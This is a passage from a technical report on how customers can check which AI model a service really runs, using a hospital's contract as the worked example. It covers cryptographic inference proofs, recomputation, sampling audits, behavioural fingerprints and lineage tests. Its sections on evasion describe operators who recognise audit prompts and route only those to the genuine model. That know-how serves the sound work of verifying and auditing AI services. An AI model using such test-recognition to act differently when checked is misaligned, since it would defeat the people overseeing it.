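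6. It reveals a few randomly chosen pieces of the committed data, with the hashes that connect them to the commitment. To keep the weights secret, it mixes in random values so that these pieces give nothing away.
7. The hospital's software checks the file against the commitment, the prompt and the response.

A random test is enough because a false result almost never passes one. Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. If the operator says that A times B equals C, a checker can pick a random column of numbers r and compare Cr with A(Br), which takes much less work than multiplying A by B. Take

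A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50] and r = (3, 5).

Both sides equal (167, 379). If the operator changes the 50 in C to 51, the left side becomes (167, 384) and the test fails. The false matrix would pass only if the second number in r were 0. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system that draws such numbers from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities, so a false result is very unlikely to pass by chance. Sable uses a refinement called the sumcheck protocol, with which the checker needs only one value derived from each matrix. The checker uses the commitment to confirm that the value for the weights comes from the committed weights.

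Proof systems also calculate with remainders after division by a prime number, so large numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Wrapping could make a false equation hold, so Solberg adds limits that keep every number too small to wrap.

### FlashProve

Earlier proofs covered small models or took a very long time. Qu, Sun and colleagues designed a faster method for language models in *zkGPT*, but tested it on GPT-2, which has only 124 million weights. The only earlier proof for Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open-weight model with about 400 billion weights, took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

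Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that proves the same model's output, on 2 November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way to detect a routing service that substitutes a cheaper model or an attacker who tampers with the response. The figures below come from Razzaq (2026), *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, and Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. They apply to a machine with one NVIDIA H100 GPU, 24 CPU cores and about 290 GB of RAM.

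| Step | Measured result |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once per commitment; covers about 16 million requests |
| Proving 24 requests of 1,024 tokens together | 221–226 seconds, or about 110 tokens per second |
| Proving one request alone | About 17 tokens per second, or roughly a minute for 1,024 tokens |
| Size of one proof | 18.78 MB, plus a 6.5 MB download once per commitment |
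| Checking one proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one; no GPU |
| GPU cost compared with ordinary serving | About 72 times on average, 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

Much of the speed comes from Maverick's design. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 17 billion of its weights for any one token, and the computation needed for a proof depends mainly on those weights. A model like Heron that used all 70 billion weights for every token would probably need about four times as much computation per token to prove.

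The speed of 110 tokens per second counts the tokens that the model reads. By default, Solberg explains, each proof checks only that the committed weights rate one token as the most likely to follow a text of up to 1,024 tokens. Proving a 400-token summary this way would take 400 proofs and, at about nine seconds each in a full batch, roughly an hour of GPU time. FlashProve can optionally check every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard than "the most likely token", which may make it easier for a substitute model to pass.

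FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, the usual way a model picks among likely tokens. It also accepts a reply that the operator has cut short as if it were complete. If the operator dropped the last line of a summary, which listed the patient's allergies, the proof would still pass. 1,024 tokens is about 750 English words, so few of the hospital's long patient records would fit.

Another difficulty is that Anthropic used a 4-bit version of Maverick published by a third party and replaced its calculations with whole-number arithmetic. According to Solberg, the resulting model's top choice for the next token differs from the 16-bit original's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If these differences occurred independently at the lower rate, only about 3% of 50-token replies would match throughout. An honest operator serving the ordinary 16-bit model therefore couldn't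 expect to prove its replies token by token. It would have to serve the whole-number version, and the hospital would have to test that version and add it to the configurations its contract allows, which currently exclude 4-bit weights.

### What the Lean proofs cover

Anthropic's model Claude helped build FlashProve. Because people can find its design choices hard to audit, the team wrote the main security guarantees in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. The proofs cover soundness (a false statement passes with only negligible probability), completeness (an honest proof passes) and zero knowledge (the proof reveals nothing about the weights).

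Pogorelec describes two programs for checking a FlashProve proof. One is written in Lean and runs slowly, but Lean proofs establish that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The other is written in C++ for everyday use and agreed with the Lean program on every test proof, which is weaker evidence than a theorem. Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, the protocol in Lean and the code that runs all match, so somebody has to compare them by hand.

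The program that creates the proofs has not been formally verified. This matters little to the hospital, because soundness has to hold even if the operator writes its own dishonest prover. It matters more to a developer with secret weights, because a fault in the prover could leak them.

Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the theorem means what people think. The cryptography company Succinct warns in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that checking this for a full cryptographic protocol can mean reading a thousand lines of Lean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) adds that readers should run their own tests before relying on AI-written Lean code. All of the theorems concern whichever weights the operator committed to, not a model's name.

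### Proving a whole reply

Solberg's system, Sable, covers more of what the hospital needs. One proof covers every token of a reply, including the random choices and the rule for stopping, so a shortened reply fails verification. The random choices depend on a nonce from the customer, combined with the prompt and the commitment, so the operator can't choose a convenient seed (the starting value for the random numbers). The proof also applies to the exact text the model received, so if the operator has added hidden instructions, the proof won't match the hospital's prompt unless the operator reveals them.

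Solberg tested Sable on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with about 32 billion weights, using one NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 GPU. A proof for 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds and cost 6.4 cents at public rental prices. A proof for 16,384 tokens, long enough for many patient records, took 398 seconds and cost 28 cents. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the whole-number model, and about 90 times as long as running a fast commercial-style setup at 8 bits. A hospital summarising a few dozen records a day might be able to afford 28 cents each.

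Sable's proofs for this model are 135 to 346 megabytes, and checking one takes 19 to 40 seconds on a single processor core. They aren't zero-knowledge, because each proof reveals small pieces of the weights, and Solberg estimates that a customer could reconstruct a whole model from about 19,000 proofs. This does no harm for Heron, whose weights are already public, but a company with a secret model can't use Sable as it stands. An operator also shouldn't put requests from two hospitals into one proof, because checking it requires every prompt in the batch.

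The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B also behaves differently from the original. Its most likely token matches the 16-bit model's at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity (prediction error) is 8.3% higher. Whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models did better on practical tests, scoring within 1.7 percentage points of the 16-bit models on a general knowledge test and a set of school mathematics problems. Neither test measures how often a summary omits an allergy.

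Another approach leaves the service unchanged and proves only part of each calculation. In *FlashProve-Next*, which is not an Anthropic project, the operator serves the model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic and commits to a record of the calculation. The record determines a random selection of blocks, and the operator proves that each selected block is correct within a rounding tolerance. The default settings guarantee detection only if at least half of the calculation is wrong. They catch an operator that sends a whole response to a smaller model, because every block is then wrong. Lowering the threshold to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the computation needed for proving about 6.6 times. The largest model for which proving has been fully measured so far has only 0.6 billion weights, and its proof took 450 seconds of GPU time.

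The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) also reveals randomly chosen parts of a committed record. It cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds for models up to Llama-2-7B, but it lacks the certainty of a full proof.

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes how services that already protect prompts by splitting the calculation among several computers can use that protection to check the model as well. One version ran about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method of the time on a single pass of Llama-2-7B, though with weaker guarantees.

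### Running the request again

Anyone can download Heron, so the hospital could rent a suitable machine for a few hours, or pay an independent laboratory, and rerun some of its requests. Checking whether each new summary matches the original word for word is an unreliable test, because the text often differs even when the operator is honest.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that commercial services give varying answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, the setting that always selects the most likely token. Rounding on the chips is part of the reason. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 1.00 and 0.004, it gets 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total becomes 1.01. GPUs add millions of numbers in an order that can depend on the software and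 on how many requests they process together, so the rounded totals can differ between runs.

Such differences are usually tiny, but they can change a word. If a model gives "penicillin" a probability of 0.6193 on the operator's machine and 0.6188 on the laboratory's, and the random draw is 0.6190, the operator's machine outputs "penicillin" and the laboratory's outputs something else. Since each new token depends on all the earlier ones, the two summaries may then have little in common.

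*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes how to keep one differing token from affecting the rest of the comparison. The checker runs the model once on the prompt and the operator's complete response, which gives the probabilities at every position based on the text the operator actually returned. The checker then applies the recorded seed and settings at each position and counts how many tokens differ from the response, so a near-tie adds only one mismatch. A single pass is also much quicker than generating the response token by token.

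*DiFR* (2025) provides one of the clearest measurements of this approach. Its token-based method, which uses a shared seed, detected a 4-bit copy of a model within 300 output tokens with an AUC above 0.999. AUC is the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen substituted sample as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. This is encouraging for the hospital, whose summaries are about that long, but subtler changes to the model may be harder to detect.

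*IMMACULATE* (2026) measures the distance between the logits of the observed run and those of an ideal run at full precision. Logits are the raw scores that a model gives each possible token before it turns them into probabilities. Rounding should give small distances with a predictable spread, while a different model or heavy quantization should give larger ones. In TOPLOC (2025), the operator sends a compact fingerprint of values from inside the model, and a checker who has the weights recomputes it and compares the two, allowing for rounding. FlashProve-Next uses a similar tolerance inside its proofs. In tests on five models, it wrongly rejected none of about 1.85 million honest matrix blocks and 1.96 million other rows of calculations.

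The hospital can't work out from an AUC how many honest responses a test will flag, because that depends on the checker's threshold. If a test wrongly flags one in 1,000 honest responses and the laboratory checks 299 of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999²⁹⁹, or about 26%. After a single flag, the laboratory should therefore repeat the check on different hardware and look at the pattern of flags across many responses.

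The operator has to supply the seed, the sampling settings and any instructions it added. The operator should not be able to choose the seed afterwards, so the hospital could use Solberg's method and derive the seed from a nonce. The laboratory also has to try both permitted precisions, 16 and 8 bits. The laboratory will see the patient's record unless the hospital submits invented records that the operator can't tell from real ones.

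Customers of a closed model don't have the weights, and they usually don't have the seed or the hidden instructions either. Only the developer, or a third party the developer trusts with the weights, can therefore rerun a request, whereas anyone can check a zero-knowledge proof.

### Checking a random sample

Proving every response would multiply the operator's costs, but checking a random sample can still reveal whether it substitutes models regularly. Suppose the operator substitutes a share r of responses and the hospital checks k responses at random. Each check misses the substitution with probability 1 − r, so the chance of catching at least one is

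1 − (1 − r)ᵏ.

If r is 1%, 299 checks give a 95% chance of catching at least one substituted response, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. The table shows how many checks are needed for other values of r, assuming a check always detects a substituted response.

| Share of responses substituted | Checks for a 95% chance of catching one | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
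| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The number of checks depends on the share the hospital wants to detect and hardly at all on how many summaries it buys. If it buys 30,000 summaries between June and August, 299 checks cover about 1% of them. Proving that 1% at 72 times the serving cost adds about 0.7 times the cost of serving all 30,000, or 0.9 times at FlashProve's highest measured overhead. If it buys 3,000, the same 299 proofs cover a tenth of the summaries and cost about seven times as much as serving all 3,000. For an operator with millions of responses a month, 299 proofs would add little to the serving cost. These estimates assume that one proof covers a whole response, as Sable's does. Recomputing 1% of traffic would add about 1% or less to the serving cost, because the checker needs only one pass over each response.

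The formula works only if the operator can't know in advance which responses the hospital will check. Otherwise, the operator can run Heron 70B for those and Heron 8B for the rest. In a safe procedure, the operator first signs every response, together with hashes of the prompt, the seed and the settings. The hospital then picks signed responses at random and asks for proofs or the information needed to rerun them. By then the operator can't change the text, and if Heron 8B wrote it, the operator can almost never show that Heron 70B would have chosen the same tokens.

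The operator might not provide proofs for the substituted responses, blaming lost records or a broken machine, so the contract should count a missing proof as a failed check. In Sable, the only legitimate reason for a missing proof is that, on rare inputs, a number exceeds its permitted range and no proof is possible. If the weights are open, the hospital can have someone repeat the calculation to confirm that this happened.

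If all 299 checks pass, the hospital has good evidence that the operator is substituting fewer than 1% of its summaries. The checks don't show whether any particular summary outside the sample was substituted. After an accident, the hospital would need to check the summary involved, so the operator has to keep the necessary records for as long as a dispute might arise.

### Who says the committed weights are Heron

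A valid proof for a particular summary is Tier 3 evidence for the output claim because it holds even if the operator wants to deceive. It depends on the cryptography being secure and the checking program being correct. Recomputation also reaches Tier 3 if someone independent of the operator does it with weights that didn't come from the operator, although it could miss a change small enough to fall within the tolerance. Checking a random sample supports the deployment claim at the same tier, with a stated chance of missing a small share of substitutions.

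None of this connects the weights to a name. The operator could commit to the weights of Heron 8B, publish the commitment under the label "Heron 70B", and attach a valid proof to every summary. The hospital would then know that the same weights wrote every summary, but not which model they belong to.

Solberg's solution is a public registry that lists the correct commitment for each model, along with a hash of the tables and other constants used in the calculation. The operator must not supply either, since a dishonest operator could choose tables that change the model's behaviour. For an open-weight model, nobody has to trust the registry, because anyone can download the developer's files, check the developer's signature, run the published conversion program and recompute both values. The conversion always gives the same result, so it avoids the problem Liu and Tsai found with quantized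 copies, which outsiders often can't reproduce.

For a closed model, outsiders can't repeat the calculation, so the developer has to sign the commitment and state which release it belongs to. This signed statement is Tier 2 evidence for the artifact claim. An evaluator may not need the release name, though, because proofs against the same commitment from the test and the public service would show that both used the same weights, without relying on the developer's chips. *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, reports that participants thought proving which version is running was feasible with current methods and commercially useful, partly because developers want to detect tampering by their own staff.

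The evaluator would still have to watch for changes in the commitment. To keep the weights secret, FlashProve limits each commitment to about 16 million requests, which a large service might use up within days. The developer must then publish a new commitment, and because commitments of this kind include random values, it will differ from the old one even if the weights are the same. The evaluator would need a further proof that both commitments contain the same weights, or would have to rely on the developer's signed statement that they do.

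## Testing a model by its behaviour

If the operator provides no signatures, hardware reports, proofs or seeds, the hospital can still send prompts and test the answers in either of two ways. An equality test, or two-sample test, checks whether the service's answers and those from a trusted copy of the model could have come from the same source. A fingerprint test compares the service's answers with records from many known models to find the most likely match.

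Either way, the hospital needs reference answers it trusts. It can collect them from a verified copy of Heron 70B on a rented machine, while customers of a closed model have to get them from the developer's service.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed the equality test that later studies commonly use as a baseline, known as MET. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the service and to the reference copy, at temperature 1 so that the answers vary. For any two answers to the same prompt, the tester counts how many positions hold the same character. If S is the average share of matching positions, the distance between the two sets is

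D = S(reference, reference) + S(service, service) − 2 × S(reference, service).

If one model wrote both sets, answers from different sets match about as often as answers from the same set, and D is close to zero. For example, if the reference answers match one another at 30% of positions, the service's answers match one another at 34%, and answers from different sets match at 22%, then D = 0.30 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.22 = 0.20.

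To check whether chance could produce a distance of 0.20, the tester pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new sets, and recalculates D. The tester repeats this many times. The service fails the test if the original D is larger than 95% of the recalculated values. An honest service fails about one time in 20.

With 10 answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for changes such as rounding and watermarking. It detected every swap between unrelated models, but it detected swaps between Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, the kind the hospital has most reason to fear, in only 75% of trials.

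In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a model) run by nine companies offering four of Meta's Llama models. They counted an endpoint as failing only if its answers differed from those of Meta's weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision, and 11 failed. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, while all those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The test could not identify the cause of a failure, since rounding, a watermark or a faulty sampling setting can all change the answers. These results may not apply to the companies' current services.

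### Naming the likeliest model

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to closed models such as GPT-5 in countries where the developers don't offer it, without documenting where the answers come from. It found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17.

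The researchers tested three of these services with eight model names each, for a total of 24 endpoints. They used LLMmap, a fingerprint test that sends a few carefully written questions and finds the closest match in a database of known models. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. On two services, "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

The 45.83% figure is not a fraud rate. Two of the 11 mismatches pointed to a larger model than the one sold, such as GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o-mini, and that substitution is unlikely to save the provider money. Zhang and colleagues don't extend the result to the 14 services they did not test. When they set up their own honest and dishonest endpoints, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of the honest cases and missed 5% of the substitutions, while MET wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%.

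A service can match a model's fingerprint and still give worse answers. All three services matched the fingerprint of Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they answered only about 37% of medical licensing questions correctly, compared with 83.82% through Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why.

Fingerprints can be much cheaper than LLMmap's. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, fingerprinted models using the fact that they are bad at choosing at random. Asked 30 times for a random number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47. Bruckner put ten such questions (a number, a colour, an animal, a coin flip and so on) in four languages to 165 models. Collecting the answers cost $34.44.

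Bruckner compared models by measuring the distance between their answers to each question, on a scale from 0 (the same answers in the same proportions) to 1 (no answers in common). The median distance per question was 0.075 between two samples from the same model and 0.489 between samples from different models. A tester must pick a threshold between those values. When the threshold was set to make the two error rates equal, the test rejected 7.3% of true claims and accepted the same share of false ones. With only eight of the 40 questions, or about 120 one-word answers, both error rates were 10.6%.

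The method worked less well when the reference answers came from a different company's copy of the same model. In 10 of 34 cases where two providers sold the same model, their answers differed more than those of the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Some of those providers may have substituted another model, but others may only have rounded the weights.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests gateways with 250 answers, 50 to each of five questions. On average, the evidence distinguished all 240 possible substitutions among 16 models from honest service. It was weakest when hy3 was served as GLM-5.3, where the average result would occur by chance about once in 200 tries.

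### Substituting only some of the answers

These tests work best if the operator replaces the claimed model for every request. If it sends one request in ten to a cheaper model, the average answer barely changes. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks instead for individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to write. This method requires the claimed model's weights, so it works for Heron but not for closed models.

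The tester sends 200 ordinary prompts, and for each answer runs the claimed weights over the text to find how improbable each token was. Let sₜ be the negative logarithm of the probability of the token at position t, Hₜ its expected value if the claimed model had picked the token, and σₜ² its variance. The answer's score is

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²).

An answer from the claimed model usually scores near zero and rarely above 3. An honest operator may use an unusual temperature, which shifts all the scores together, so the tester first finds the temperature that best centres them. The tester then counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares the count with a limit set by running the genuine model in 16 to 19 configurations that honest operators use.

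On 26 endpoints that appeared honest, the method raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of audits. It detected most substitutions but had serious gaps. The table shows how often it detected that a service sold as Qwen3.8-27B was sending 10% of its requests elsewhere.

| Model that wrote 10% of the answers | Short answers, fixed settings | Longer answers, provider's default settings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (another family) | 100% | 100% |
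| Qwen3.8-Flash (smaller relative) | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (previous generation, different design) | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (previous release), served by an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (previous release), served by its developer | 42% | 0% |

Doubling the sample to 400 requests raised the 33% to 62% but left the 0% unchanged. So passing the test is weak evidence that an operator isn't mixing in last year's version of the same model. In the short-answer tests, MET detected none of the 10% substitutions once its limit also allowed for the same honest configurations.

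### Honest services that fail

An operator can change a model's answers without changing its weights. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined 75 endpoints on OpenRouter and found that 44% departed from the model's official prompt format, in some cases because the provider had added a hidden system prompt. They then tested five models under three added system messages, with the weights unchanged. MET wrongly flagged 10 of the 15 combinations, and RUT, another text-based test, flagged 8. MET flagged three of the five models even when the added system message was a single space.

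Whether this is a false accusation depends on the claim. The hospital's contract forbids added instructions, so a sensitive test would help to expose an operator that inserted some. The result still wouldn't show that the weights were wrong.

Wang and colleagues propose identifying a model by the tools it chooses rather than by what it writes. Models that work as agents can call outside programs, and each tends to choose some more often than others. The tester asks the model to arrange a meeting or send an email, offers several equally suitable tools, such as Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, and records the choice. With 20 such tasks and 50 tries at each, the method distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 models. It wrongly flagged one of the 15 combinations with an added system message.

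The text-based tests also separated all 630 pairs, so the tool-choice test's advantage is that it makes fewer false accusations, and 15 combinations is a small sample. Lu and colleagues, whose CertClaim method lists the permitted configurations as part of the claim, got a much worse result when they rebuilt the tool-choice test from its published description. Their version flagged 20% of honest coding services, even in the services' default configuration. Some of the gap may come from differences between the two versions.

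A substituted model can be harder to detect when the switch happens partway through a conversation. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) studies a gateway that sends the first four turns to the genuine model and the rest to a cheaper one. Later turns cost more because the customer's software resends the whole conversation each time, so the switch saves 52–61% of the bill. The cheaper model also tends to copy the style of the earlier replies. A text classifier recognised DeepSeek presented as Claude Sonnet 97% of the time in an ordinary conversation, but only 72% of the time after such a switch. When the cheaper model was Claude Haiku, a smaller model from the same developer as Sonnet, the rate fell from 87% to 54%.

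A genuine model's answers also change as a conversation grows. Tian put random-number questions to genuine models partway through long conversations and compared their answers with reference answers from new conversations. The test wrongly flagged Claude Sonnet in 28% of sessions and Google's Gemma 27B in all of them. Bruckner had found such answers stable, but only in new conversations.

Tian's remedy is to give the genuine model the same conversation. At each turn under test, the tester sends the full history to the developer's own service four times, then ranks the suspect reply among the four genuine ones by how closely it resembles the claimed model's writing. If the suspect service runs the claimed model, its reply is equally likely to take any of the five places. Its chance of coming last in a single turn is one in five, which is weak evidence, but its chance of coming last in four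 turns running is one in 625. In tests on two closed models, the method wrongly flagged 5.6% of genuine sessions and caught 81% of substitutions after four turns. The 16 extra calls cost about 45 cents for Claude Sonnet.

### Testing against every permitted configuration

CertClaim applies a similar idea to the operator's settings. Lu and colleagues wrongly flagged 68.6% of honest audits of Qwen3.5-27B when they compared services with a single reference configuration. When they allowed all nine permitted configurations, they wrongly flagged 1.4% using the same measurements.

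A larger sample makes the first error more likely. Suppose Heron, asked for a number from 1 to 10, answers 7 in 60% of tries by default and in 50% with a permitted system prompt. An honest operator uses that prompt, and the tester compares n of its answers with n from the default configuration. The measured difference has a standard error (typical random variation) of about 0.7/√n. With 50 answers on each side, this is 0.1, as large as the real difference, so the operator will usually pass. With 5,000, it is 0.01, a tenth of the real difference, so the operator will almost always fail. The test correctly detects that the configurations behave differently, but the tester wanted to know whether the weights were Heron's.

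Lu and colleagues prove that whenever a permitted configuration differs at all from the reference, a test that can detect the difference will almost certainly flag an honest operator using that configuration, given a large enough sample. In their experiments, the average false-accusation rate across six settings rose from 23.7% to 37.0% as they increased the coding tasks from one batch to four. When the test allowed for every permitted configuration, the rate stayed at or below 3.9%. Widening the tolerance around the default doesn't work, because a tolerance wide enough to pass every honest operator caught only 26.3% of substitutes.

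CertClaim works in three steps:

1. The tester runs the genuine model on coding tasks in every permitted configuration and records several measurements, such as the order in which the agent inspects, edits and tests code, and how many calls it makes.
2. The tester gives the service the same kind of tasks, takes the same measurements, and adds some short separate questions that are more sensitive to the weights.
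3. For each configuration g, the tester shuffles the old and new measurements together, much as in MET, and calculates a p-value, pg. This is the chance of a difference at least this large if the service were running the genuine model in configuration g. The tester rejects the claim only if every one of these values is 0.05 or less.

The third step keeps the risk of a false accusation at or below 5%, however many configurations are on the list and however large the sample. An honest operator is using one of the listed configurations, and the p-value for that one has at most a 5% chance of being 0.05 or lower. Rejection requires every configuration's p-value to be that low.

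A dishonest operator might serve a 4-bit copy whose working behaviour fits one permitted configuration and whose answers to the short questions fit another. CertClaim therefore requires a single configuration to fit all the measurements. This rule caught every 4-bit copy of Qwen3.5-27B that Lu and colleagues served in a permitted configuration. A looser rule, which compared each measurement with whichever configuration fit it best, caught 66.7% of them.

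Lu and colleagues compared CertClaim with six earlier methods on eight claimed models, using 44 models in all. The table shows the number of test settings in which each method's false-accusation rate was statistically compatible with the 5% target.

| Method | What it compares | Settings that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| MET | Text of the answers | 1 of 18 |
| RUT | Rank of each answer among answers from the claimed weights | 0 of 13 |
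| LLMmap | Answers to specially written questions | 11 of 18 |
| KBF | Repeatable mistakes at the edge of a model's knowledge | 12 of 18 |
| IRIS | "Random" numbers | 7 of 18 |
| AgentProv | Choices among equivalent tools | 0 of 18 |
| CertClaim | Several measurements, against every permitted configuration | 18 of 18 |

CertClaim also detected substitutes better, with an average AUC of 0.992, while none of the other methods exceeded 0.77. The older methods were at a disadvantage here because they were mostly designed for simpler services, in which the customer sets the sampling and the prompt.

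An operator that knows the method can try to evade it. If it sent half of the coding sessions to a substitute model, one batch of tasks still exposed it in 88.3–100% of audits. But if it also recognised the short separate questions and answered half of them with the genuine model, detection of the 4-bit copy fell to 15%. The coding tasks can also reveal that an audit is under way. Given ten leaked audits, a simple classifier recognised at least 99.6% of audits built from invented tasks, but only 1.1% of those built from real bug reports in public software projects.

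The guarantee holds only if the list of configurations is complete and the operator stays in one configuration during the audit. If the operator uses a reasonable setting that isn't on the list, the test can again falsely accuse it. The tester also has to run the genuine model several times in every configuration, so the work grows with each one the contract permits.

### How many of the flags are false

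Even a test with a known error rate can mislead, because the share of its flags that are false depends on how many services are dishonest. Suppose a gateway tests 100 services, of which 10 are dishonest, and its test catches 80% of dishonest services and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. On average, it will flag 8 dishonest services and 4.5 honest ones, so 36% of its flags will be false.

If d is the share of services that are dishonest, p the detection rate and f the false-accusation rate, the share of flags that are false is

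(1 − d)f / ((1 − d)f + dp).

The same test gives very different results in different markets.

| Dishonest services in 100 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 4.95 | 86% |
| 10 | 8 | 4.5 | 36% |
| 50 | 40 | 2.5 | 6% |

Lu and colleagues measured a 68.6% false-accusation rate against a single configuration. At that rate, if 10 services were dishonest, the gateway would also flag about 62 honest ones, and nearly nine in ten flags would be false.

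Testing the flagged services again helps if the errors are independent. In the original example, a second round would flag 6.4 of the 8 dishonest services and about 0.2 of the 4.5 honest ones, so only 3% of the remaining flags would be false. But if an honest service failed because of an unlisted system prompt, it will fail the second round for the same reason. In that case, the gateway would do better to ask the operator about its settings or run a different kind of test.

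### Testing whether one model descends from another

Claims that one model descends from another need other methods. If both models' weights are public, a tester can compare them directly. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) uses the attention matrices, which control how a model draws on earlier text. The tester calculates the standard deviation of the numbers in each matrix, layer by layer, to get a curve for each type of matrix. If one model was made by further training the other, their curves tend to have the same shape.

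In July 2025, the anonymous group behind that method reported a correlation of 0.927 between the curves of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated pairs usually score about 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied that its model derived from Qwen, and the group's public analysis went offline. According to *modelDNA*, the argument continued in the international press, but no neutral party could rerun the analysis.

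The modelDNA tool is meant to make such checks routine. It combines four ways of comparing weights and reads only 100–300 megabytes of a model that takes up about 15 gigabytes. In its main test, it found the right parent for all 13 derived models and reported no link in 107 unrelated pairs. It can also estimate each parent's share in a merged model, since the merged weights are roughly a weighted average of the parents' weights. For one merge with published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291.

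The tool missed a 48-layer model that its developer had built by enlarging a 32-layer one. Someone can also hide a model's origin from three of the four comparisons by rearranging its weights without changing its behaviour. The fourth comparison uses singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs and don't change under such rearrangement. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) uses them to separate models of independent origin from models in the same series.

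No comparison of weights can detect distillation, because the student learns from the teacher's outputs and shares none of its weights. The first experiment in *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) used small networks of known ancestry, with 30 related pairs and 22 that counted as unrelated. Several weight comparisons sorted all 52 pairs correctly by the paper's definition, but that definition counted six pairs of a teacher and its distilled student as unrelated. Cisco's rules count formal distillation as descent, so under those rules the same results would include six missed links.

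Behavioural tests can detect distillation in principle, since the student learns to behave like its teacher. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) found that distillation makes it harder, but not impossible, to tell the student's answers from the teacher's. To identify the teacher, *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) compares the student with the base model it started from, which helps isolate what distillation changed. If the teacher's text carried a watermark, the student may retain traces of it. *Watermark Basins* (2026) used these traces to detect 45% of distilled models at a strict threshold where an earlier method detected 1.3%.

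Behaviour is only a rough guide to a model's ancestry. Bruckner assigned each model to the family of its nearest neighbour and was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own, gave answers as close to those of an open-weight Qwen model as two samples from the same model usually are to each other. This might justify asking Writer about the model's origin, but Bruckner treats it as a statistical finding, not an accusation. One NVIDIA model with documented Llama weights resembled Qwen models more than any Llama, so further training can evidently hide a model's real parent from this kind of test.

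### What a match is worth

Identity proofing involves a similar trade-off when a provider compares an applicant's face with the portrait on a licence. Software scores their similarity, and the provider chooses a threshold for accepting the match. Lowering the threshold admits more impostors but turns away fewer rightful owners. Bruckner borrowed the experimental design from biometrics, including the terms "genuine" and "impostor" for the two kinds of trial.

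The hospital must be sure the reference answers came from the real Heron, just as a provider must validate a licence before relying on its photograph. A model's behaviour can vary, as a person's appearance can, so CertClaim in effect keeps a reference for each permitted variation and rejects a model only if its behaviour matches none of them.

A behavioural test is Tier 1 evidence for a deployment claim, or for a lineage claim if it compares ancestry. It ranks no higher because the operator has signed nothing and can use the genuine model to answer any test it recognises. Tian trained a simple classifier that recognised 98% of common test questions and mistook only 1% of ordinary requests for tests.

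The hospital can strengthen its Tier 1 evidence by mixing invented patient records with the day's real requests at irregular times. Asking more questions would also reduce chance errors, provided the reference covers both permitted precisions. Neither step raises the tier, because the hospital would still be inferring from the text which weights were used.

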